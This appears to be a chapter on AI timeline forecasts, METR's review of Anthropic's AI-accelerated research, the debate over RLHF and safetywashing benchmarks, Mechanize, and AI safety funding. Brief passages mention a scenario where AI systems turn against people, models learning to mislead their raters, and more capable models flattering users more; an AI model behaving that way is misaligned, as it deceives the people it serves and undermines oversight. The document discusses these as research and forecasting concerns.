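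In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her median estimate for powerful AI forward by ten years, to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so partly because she now set a lower bar. An AI that could do most AI research would be enough, since it could then help build the remaining capabilities, and developers might be able to train such a system on fairly short tasks.

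When Alexander returned to the subject in February 2026, he judged Cotra's premises impressively correct and found that they had mostly held up where her contemporaries challenged them. But he thought her conclusion was about twenty years too late, and a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him. A few wrong assumptions can move the date a long way. In the example above, correcting two growth rates that were too low brings it forward by 13 years without changing the brain estimate, the anchors or the structure of the argument.

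### A prize for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's programme for improving the long-term future, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could change its mind about AI. It published its own estimates of a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 15% chance that AGI, if it came by 2070, would lead to an existential catastrophe through loss of control. An essay would win if it moved either estimate far enough up or down.

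The Fund offered so much because its grants depended on the numbers. If the 15% also applied to AGI that arrived by 2043, the two figures implied a 3% chance of catastrophe by this route in about twenty years:

20% × 15% = 3%

If an essay had persuaded the Fund to cut its 20% estimate to 2%, its estimate of this risk would have fallen to 0.3%, and preventing pandemics might then have looked like a better use of the money. Raising the 20% to 80% would have been a reason to spend much faster. A $1.5 million prize is worth the money if it keeps a foundation from misdirecting hundreds of millions.

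In prizes like this, the people who hold the opinion also judge whether someone has changed it, which is an obvious weakness. The Future Fund never reached the judging stage because FTX collapsed in November, before the deadline. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes.

### AI 2027

By 2025 forecasters had a better basis for extrapolation than comparisons with the brain. METR had timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and measured how long a task AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate. Over six years this "time horizon" had doubled about every seven months. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* warned at the time that many people were wrongly treating the trend as proof that AGI would arrive within five years. It argued that the study offered little evidence about AGI, except against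 the most aggressive forecasts.

The most famous forecast to use the trend was *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive, which Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published in April 2025. They first estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that matches the company's best engineers at any programming task but works much faster and more cheaply. In one method, they extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. In another, they estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tests, then added time for what the tests left out, such as working in very large programs. From there, they assumed that each advance would speed up research and bring the next one sooner. In the story's darker version, AI systems turn against people by about 2030.

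According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*. They kept the 2027 date because he still considered it the most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. His main target was the assumption that the horizon might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The later ones take 5.4 months, 4.9 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into five years:

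6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

On such a curve, AI's starting capability hardly matters. A system that begins with a one-hour horizon needs ten doublings to reach about 1,000 hours, which takes 39 months. A system that begins a thousand times lower, at three and a half seconds, needs twenty doublings but takes only 53 months. With steady six-month doublings, the two systems would take 60 and 120 months. The assumption that doubling times shrink therefore produces much of the result, and titotal thought the evidence for it was thin. He also found that a graph the authors had circulated did not match the model they had run. He did not mind people building rough models, but he objected to others basing major life decisions on them.

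Lifland thanked him, corrected several errors and defended the central assumption. He reasoned that an AI that can reliably do a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, so later doublings should be easier. That seems plausible, but it doesn't establish whether each doubling should be 10% or 2% shorter, and the date depends on which it is.

The authors, who now work together as the AI Futures Project, replaced the model that December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because they now expected less help from AI before that point. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that the articles contained substantial errors. The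 group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and these forecasters published every revision. Still, Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in a single quarter, when he thought only two or three years were left. Anyone who had planned a career around the December figure would have had to revise that plan by April.

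### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The largest revision followed a report about Anthropic, which had committed itself to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI helped it make two years of progress in one. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February account of this risk in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In August, Anthropic reported that its models were still below that threshold and invited METR to check.

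METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR published its review on 5 November. According to the review, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple was 1.3 or 3.

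The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. From October 2025 it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one. People were still in charge, and AI systems helped mostly as their assistants.

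Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would not move 12 times as fast. If half of a project's time goes to work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half goes to waiting for experiments to finish, the project still takes 54% of the original time, which makes it less than twice as fast.

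Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic than it is. METR saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop the acceleration within 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several times during the investigation.

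Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but it means the public has to trust METR, which depends on Anthropic for access. Outsiders can't confirm the acceleration from the public models alone either, because it is clear only when the unreleased ones are included.

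The report nevertheless changed many forecasts. Cotra, describing the work of her colleagues at METR, thought Anthropic had already passed its own threshold. Lifland's median for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could do all the work of AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the AI Futures Project's forecasters as expecting such a system in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They added that, if METR was right, the acceleration was five months ahead of the original *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had put the chance of progress this fast at about 4%.

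Mowshowitz thought superintelligence in 2027 was a real possibility but somewhat less likely than not, and worried that some people were starting to treat it as the baseline. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The question is fair, but an outside check is worth more than a company's own claims, even with most of the evidence missing. The many forecasts that shortened in November are not all independent evidence, though. The AI Futures Project named the METR report as its biggest influence, so if METR misread Anthropic's data, much of the new consensus is wrong for the same reason.

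Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had changed his forecast for different reasons a few weeks earlier. He came to think that full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, partly because of a test of "research taste", the judgement that good scientists use in experiments. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), the best model beat a baseline set by 24 human experts at about a thirtieth of their cost. The test covered only how to design experiments and interpret the results, not how to choose which problems to work on.

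### Longer forecasts, and forecasts of different things

Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, thinks these forecasts describe how AI performs on tests rather than in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on what their staff use AI for. Real research tasks are messier than benchmarks, and the ones that AI could finish were far shorter than METR's trend implies. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam left out Anthropic because it had not released comparable data. He and METR could both be right, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and he looked at less well-specified ones. The important question for 2027 is how much of AI research is well specified, and nobody outside the companies has good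 figures on that.

Ege Erdil, who later co-founded the automation company Mechanize, argued in 2025 that AI would need decades to take over the economy. His median estimate for when AI could do all remote work was about 2045. He doubted that many AI systems doing research could speed up progress much by thinking, because they would still have to wait for experiments that need scarce computing power. METR did not find such a bottleneck, which counts against his argument, but its finding covers only the next year at one company.

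Toby Ord, co-founder of Giving What We Can, argued in a series of essays in 2025 that companies had achieved much of their recent progress by using more reinforcement learning and by letting models compute for longer before they answered. Both become expensive quickly, so he doubted that companies could keep increasing them at the same rate. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts that year, and the median expert thought that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity or the car. Someone could accept that forecast and still expect AI to automate its own research in 2028, since the car took decades to change how people lived.

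Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences like this in what people are forecasting:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | AI causes a change as large as the industrial revolution | 15% by 2036, 50% by about 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | The same, with a lower bar in mind | 50% by about 2040 |
| Erdil | 2025 | AI can do all remote work | 50% by about 2045 |
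| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | An AI company would sooner lose its software engineers than its AI coders | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI can do 90% of knowledge work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Alexander's forecast in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, also distinguishes what AI can do from how much it is used. He thinks there is only an even chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of it. A union leader should therefore care most about when AI is widely used, while someone who fears that AI will escape control should care about when it becomes capable, whether or not businesses are using it.

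Erdil, who forecasts 2045, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts 2027, disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. Definitions alone can't explain the gap, since all remote work and all white-collar work are nearly the same thing. Alexander calls the question of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He says it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or could "go vertical", and he doesn't think anyone knows which.

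### What to do with two years, or with twenty

If powerful AI is two years away, the useful work is whatever people and institutions already in place can finish in that time. Security staff can make models harder to steal. Researchers can improve the tools used to detect misbehavior by AI agents. Officials can draft emergency powers, and campaigners can press for a pause. The AI Futures Project's forecasters concluded from their new timelines that a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, was incredibly urgent. On this schedule, a student who begins a doctorate in 2026 will contribute very little, and so will a new university group that hopes its members will be senior officials in the 2040s.

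If powerful AI is twenty years away, nearly all of that changes. Doctorates and university groups become some of the best investments available, because people who enter the field early can teach others. Theoretical research of the kind MIRI used to do has time to fail several times and still succeed. Lawmakers can pass a modest law, see what it gets wrong and amend it. But an emergency campaign may use up its supporters' energy and credibility fifteen years too soon.

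The choice between them depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. Suppose a student can start safety work now and do one unit of good, or study for five years and do four units, but none at all if powerful AI arrives first. Studying is better on average as long as the chance of AI arriving within five years is below 75%:

4 × (1 − 0.75) = 1

Alexander's forecast implies a 25% to 50% chance of powerful AI by 2031, so the student should study. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast is right, the chance could well be above 75%, and the student should start now. A student can therefore be right to enrol even if they think powerful AI is more likely than not to arrive before they graduate.

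That sum assumes that a unit of good is worth the same whenever AI arrives, but many people in AI safety think it is worth more if AI comes soon. If AI takes twenty years, thousands of people who are now children will work on the problem, but if it takes two, only the people already in the field can help. This is a strong reason to give early dates more weight than their probability alone warrants. But the work also needs a chance of succeeding. Mowshowitz says he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. If he is right, and nobody can slow development down, then effort achieves least on the shortest timelines and might do more good if AI arrives in 2032.

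Expecting powerful AI later than it actually arrives is a much worse mistake than expecting it too soon. People caught out by an early arrival may lose everything they were trying to protect, with their best work half finished. Those who prepare too soon lose more ordinary things, such as a degree, their savings or a foundation's endowment. They may also lose the trust of politicians who remember being told that 2027 would be decisive. That doesn't mean everyone should plan for 2027, because a movement that has spent its money and exhausted its staff by 2028 will be in a poor position if the danger arrives in 2035.

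Mowshowitz advises distrusting any plan that would take too long if powerful AI arrives in 2027, and any plan that has no fallback if it doesn't. Few individuals can meet both conditions, because they have to choose, for example, between leaving a doctorate and finishing it. A funder can come much closer by paying for both security work this year and doctoral students. Some projects are useful on either schedule. For example, a law that requires certain safeguards once AI reaches a measured level of ability doesn't depend on anyone predicting the year correctly, as long as it passes before AI reaches that level.

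The forecasts also assume that nobody acts to delay powerful AI. The AI Futures Project gave its 2027 date on the condition that there would be no substantial deliberate slowdown. If campaigners won a pause, powerful AI would arrive later, and the forecast would look wrong to anyone who had forgotten the condition. People who had kept up slower work on alignment theory or training new researchers would then have the time they needed to finish it.

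## Whether safety advocates should advance AI capabilities

Extra time before powerful AI arrives is useful only if safety research gets further because of it. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule that follows from this, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Effective altruists call this differential progress. Even if nobody can stop an invention, people may be able to influence which inventions come first.

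Suppose alignment needs 12 more years of work and dangerous AI is 10 years away, so alignment will be two years late. A project that saves three years of alignment work but brings dangerous AI forward by one year would close the gap. A project that saves one year of alignment work but brings dangerous AI forward by two would widen the gap to three years, despite its progress on alignment.

In practice nobody knows either number, and a lot of research affects both. An AI system that understands what people want is less likely to do something terrible by mistake, but it is also a better product, which attracts investment. Safety advocates have argued about this tradeoff most in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Christiano helped invent.

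### Did alignment research start the race?

A language model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. RLHF corrects this by training the model to give answers people prefer.

When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore had little interest in his concern about how such training might fail in very capable systems. He hoped a working version would get people to study those failures. By the time he left in early 2021, colleagues were putting the method into products. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users by January, according to the bank UBS.

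That month, Christiano (2023) defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers usually have to build a basic solution before they can make progress on harder problems. The fear that a model will learn to mislead its raters, for example, is easier to investigate once someone has trained a model on ratings. Several proposals for supervising more capable systems use the same techniques.

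He thought the harm was small. Safety researchers were few and were not trying to speed up AI, so they probably accounted for little of its progress. Companies could also get most of the commercial benefit of RLHF by training models to imitate good answers. His "wild guess" was that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He compared avoiding RLHF in order to slow AI down to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters reject new ones.

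In the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was an easily accessible chatbot and people had not noticed how good language models already were. He was willing to accept the $10 billion figure after the critic put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that the resulting 2–5% increase in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks.

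The critic thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as the average, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If so, Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks becomes three to ten. RLHF would then have been worthwhile if it saved alignment researchers more than ten weeks, which seems likely because so much later research builds on it. But the critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse. This possibility is harder to dismiss, because a company in a close race may cut its safety work as well as reach AGI sooner.

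There was little evidence on whether RLHF made the difference. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which became notorious for its hostility a few weeks after Christiano's post, seemed to support the critic. It had apparently not been through RLHF, and the critic called it "economically unviable", but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

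Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had achieved nothing if companies would have developed it anyway, and had done harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. He was right, but if he counts the benefits of having RLHF sooner, he can't dismiss the harms as inevitable. If companies would otherwise have developed it two years later, his work gave safety researchers two more years to study its failures, but it also gave companies two more years with a better product.

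Some people in AI safety concluded that they should leave RLHF to the companies, which need it for their products, and work on the problems it won't solve. That is sensible advice now that every large developer uses such methods, but it would have been less useful in 2017, when few people thought RLHF was practical.

### Safety scores that measure capability

Christiano himself warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested a broader version of that assumption. They examined whether safety benchmarks really measure general capability. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in general capability as improvements in safety.

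The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis to combine the 12 scores into a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

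| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
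| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. MT-Bench, which measures roughly what RLHF is meant to improve, correlated more strongly with capability than the ordinary capability tests did with one another. A company can therefore expect to raise its score by training a bigger model, and can advertise the result as alignment. Ren and colleagues also blamed researchers who describe ordinary work as safety to win grants, and a habit of counting anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety research.

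The negative numbers are a reason not to simply wait for better models. More capable models flattered their users more and knew more that could help someone make weapons. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to set aside the problems that larger models will solve anyway and concentrate on those that will persist or get worse. This advice applies the principle of differential progress to the choice of research topic.

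However, a high correlation doesn't prove that a particular piece of safety research is worthless, because the study compared different models, whereas a researcher usually tries to improve one. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because it also rewards being right. But a researcher who improves one model's score without changing its accuracy has still improved its calibration. Ren and colleagues accepted this but thought people would ignore any rule about holding accuracy fixed once a benchmark became popular. They preferred a measure that separates calibration from accuracy and had a correlation of only 20.1%.

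The percentages also describe models from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking the correlations as training methods change, because some tests that once measured something distinct no longer did. The study provides stronger evidence that researchers need to measure the overlap than it does about which safety work overlaps with capabilities in 2026.

### Smaller jumps and longer leads

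Christiano also argued that slowing AI down could be dangerous because it could create an "overhang", a gap between what developers could build with the money, chips and ideas available and what they have built so far. If the largest training run costs $1 billion when AI gets close to transforming the world, a company that sees the opportunity could quickly spend ten times as much, and its next model might be far more capable. Such a jump would be harder if training runs already cost $10 billion. He expected most useful safety work to happen on systems close to the dangerous level, so he wanted people to have as long as possible with those systems.

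This argument works best for resources that accumulate while nobody uses them. Money does, but if AI companies buy fewer chips, manufacturers will build fewer factories, and engineers who never run a huge training project don't learn how to do it. A pause would therefore leave a smaller overhang than the argument implies. A pause could also be worthwhile even if capabilities then jumped. If developers stopped for four years and then made up two of them at once, dangerous AI would still come two years later than otherwise. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much safety researchers can do without the newest systems. MIRI's theorists could do a lot, but researchers who rely on experiments could do much less.

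A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that people who suddenly realised how capable AI could be might agree not to rush ahead. He also thought more advanced AI would help reckless developers as much as careful ones, and he would trust it less.

Anthropic's progress in 2026 also counts against the argument. Companies had been spending heavily for years, yet progress sped up once AI began to help with the research, and METR did not think faster growth in computing power was the cause. Christiano could reply that the acceleration would have been worse if companies had also been able to increase their spending tenfold. That may be true, but it means early spending can only make a jump smaller.

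Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a different reason to go faster in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him that spring. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to stay well ahead of China. He reasoned that a two-year lead would let the leader spend several months on alignment at the critical moment and still be ahead, while a two-month lead would leave no time to spare.

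Faster research lengthens a lead only if rivals can't copy it. If an American company makes six months of progress and China steals the results, the lead stays the same and everyone has six months less to prepare. RLHF gave nobody a lasting lead, because OpenAI published it. Aschenbrenner knew about this problem and said AI companies were protecting their secrets very badly. His argument therefore supports better security more strongly than it supports faster research.

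The leader must also be willing to use its lead to slow down. A two-year lead over China does little for safety if a company has a close competitor in San Francisco, because that competitor would overtake it during a six-month pause. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take control of the most advanced work. That might solve the problem, but a researcher who speeds up AI before then is betting that government control will solve it.

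### Mechanize

Aschenbrenner and Christiano both wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but in April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to speed up AI for its own sake. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks and forecasts AI progress, and it got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. The three founded Mechanize to automate all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described the ridicule that followed.

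Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. For example, an agent might have to repair a large program and get a reward if it then works. After enough attempts at enough tasks, the agent should become better at real jobs. The founders thought existing models were too unreliable, and too poor at long tasks, to do most paid work.

The founders argued that automating labour would cause explosive economic growth and much higher living standards, and that the world should have these benefits as soon as possible. They had publicly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time. Barnett said the company was betting that AI's main value would come from broad automation, not from "geniuses in a data center". Erdil expected AI to need decades to take over the economy, which would leave more time to correct mistakes. The founders also argued that full automation was coming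 whoever built it. Critics thought this was a way to escape responsibility. The argument also weakens the founders' own case, because a company that doesn't affect when automation arrives can't claim credit for bringing its benefits sooner.

The case for speed is stronger if the founders are right about the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose full automation would lead to medical advances that prevent half of those deaths. Bringing it forward by a year would then save 30 million people, out of about eight billion alive:

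30 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.4%

Someone who counts only living people should therefore want the extra speed if it raises the risk of extinction by less than about 0.4 percentage points, while a longtermist would accept almost no increase. People who think the danger is remote could easily believe that the increase would be below 0.4 points. Christiano, who puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control within three years at 15%, could not be confident that losing a year of preparation would add so little.

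Barnett's distinction between broad automation and geniuses in a data centre is also hard to maintain. Mechanize started with software engineering, the work AI companies most need to automate if they want AI to improve itself. One effective altruist argued at the time that nobody could automate the whole economy without greatly speeding up the race to build superhuman AI researchers.

Many effective altruists were angry. *Jeroen W's Shortform* warned of "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with EA connections start a company that ends up making AI more powerful. Critics had already complained that Epoch was slow to disclose OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, one of its mathematics benchmarks. According to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the launch "approximate confirmation that Epoch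 research was directly feeding into frontier capability work".

Others asked whether Epoch owed its donors a refund. In early 2023 it had asked for enough money to operate until September 2025, and some donors might have refused if they had known how its views would change. But donors had paid for research on AI trends, which Epoch had delivered, and nobody identified a promise that Epoch or Mechanize's founders had broken. Critics sometimes said that Open Philanthropy's money had funded Mechanize, but when someone asked for evidence, the only answer was that the foundation had funded the founders' previous employer.

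Epoch publicly wished the three founders well. Jaime Sevilla, its co-founder and head, stayed at Epoch and said that his opinions were not those of the organisation, whose staff disagreed with one another. He had started it to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He worried about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence, but not much about a violent AI takeover, and on balance he wanted AI to develop faster. He admitted that one of his reasons was selfish: explosive growth in 10 years instead of 20 might make a big difference to the health of his older relatives. He also pointed out that *AI 2027* and "Situational Awareness", which he disagreed with, both relied heavily on Epoch's work.

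That is a good defence of Epoch's research, but it also shows why critics were uneasy. Accurate forecasts help a government prepare, but they also help an investor or a start-up decide what to build. Some effective altruists concluded that their organisations should hire people who share their values. This would be risky for a forecasting group, because if it employs only worried people, it will have trouble convincing others that its forecasts are honest. Others worried more about financial incentives, because an optimist who founds an AI company has a strong financial reason to stay optimistic.

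Effective altruists disagreed about Mechanize. Marcus Abramovitch, a hedge fund manager who calls himself an effective altruist, invested in it and said the founders had thought more deeply about AI than anyone he knew. He was much more afraid of the data centre full of geniuses that he believed OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to build than of Mechanize.

Mechanize said in early 2026 that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. By August Google was negotiating to hire some of its staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) put the staff at about 35, which makes the price more than $40 million per employee. In September IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report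 that Google had completed the deal and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind since August. The $1.5 billion figure came from people familiar with the talks, and the final price may have been different.

The founders are still arguing with people who fear AI. In December, Erdil and Kokotajlo appeared together on the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, a Mechanize investor, according to a weekly roundup by Zvi Mowshowitz.

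Mechanize's critics in 2025 were right that its work would strengthen a frontier AI company. Google wanted that work to help it catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in programming. If Google succeeds, the leading companies will have a closer rival and less room to slow down. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, that is worse for safety than helping the leader get further ahead.

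## The FTX collapse and the few funders who pay for AI safety

Like Epoch AI, much of the AI safety community depended on Open Philanthropy's money. The foundation kept funding Epoch after the quarrel over Mechanize. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the foundation, by then called Coefficient Giving.

Very few donors have been willing to fund AI safety. One estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts total spending in the field at about $9 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who both made their fortunes from internet companies, funded much of the growth that followed. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

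Moskovitz's money also reached the field indirectly. In 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers, received about 40% of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also provided a quarter of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024. A researcher who applied to several funders could therefore be asking for Moskovitz's money more than once.

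### The Future Fund

In February 2022 the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund, giving the field a third very rich donor. By August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, slightly more than SFF gave in all of 2023. Its grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. Smaller grants paid for a course on safety in machine learning and a survey about when AI would outperform people.

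FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The FTX Future Fund's team, which included MacAskill and Leopold Aschenbrenner, had resigned the day before and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. Charities that had hired people expecting these grants had to find the money elsewhere or let them go.

Grantees also had to return many of the donations made after 11 August, because US bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim certain payments made in the 90 days before a filing. An estate can sometimes reclaim older payments too, if the money came from a fraud. A charity that had done nothing wrong could therefore owe money it had already spent on salaries.

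Sam Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. His crimes damaged effective altruism more than an ordinary donor's would have, because the movement had helped to shape him. When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill encouraged him to earn a lot and give it away, and effective altruists later cited him as proof that the idea worked. AFP reports that the movement grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism says it is now recovering, and points to attendance at its New York conference in October 2026.

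Bankman-Fried was also an early investor in Anthropic, through FTX and his trading firm Alameda Research, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 to help repay FTX's creditors, so neither the creditors nor the Future Fund's former grantees gained from the huge rise in Anthropic's value over the next two years.

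### One funder's share

AI safety became more dependent on its largest funder after FTX collapsed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the charity Wild Animal Initiative, thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and that may be true of animal charities. The table, in millions of dollars, takes its 2023 figures from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and the rest from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants.

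| Funder | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 46 | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | – | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | – | 0 | 45 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 4 | 1 | 4 |
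| Five smaller funders | – | 31 | 89 |
| Total | 80 | 566 | 1,852 |

Open Philanthropy gave about 57% of the total in 2023, and Coefficient Giving gave about 72% in 2025. Coefficient's own giving will more than double in 2026, but its share should fall to about 54% because other funders are growing too. The second-largest amount in the 2026 column, from the OpenAI Foundation, is uncertain because by 1 November the foundation had still not published a list of the safety grants it said in June that it was finalising. Without those grants, Coefficient's share would be about 62%.

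Many of these figures are best guesses, some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and the 2023 column covers only three funders. The table also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put that at about $32 million a year for four companies in 2023, by multiplying the estimated size of each safety team by roughly twice a typical salary. The companies have grown so much since then that the estimate is now of little use.

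Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone to technical safety, security and training people for the field. It is spending faster because it thinks transformative AI may arrive soon. One grant of $160 million, to an organisation called Resolution, was more than three times everything Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

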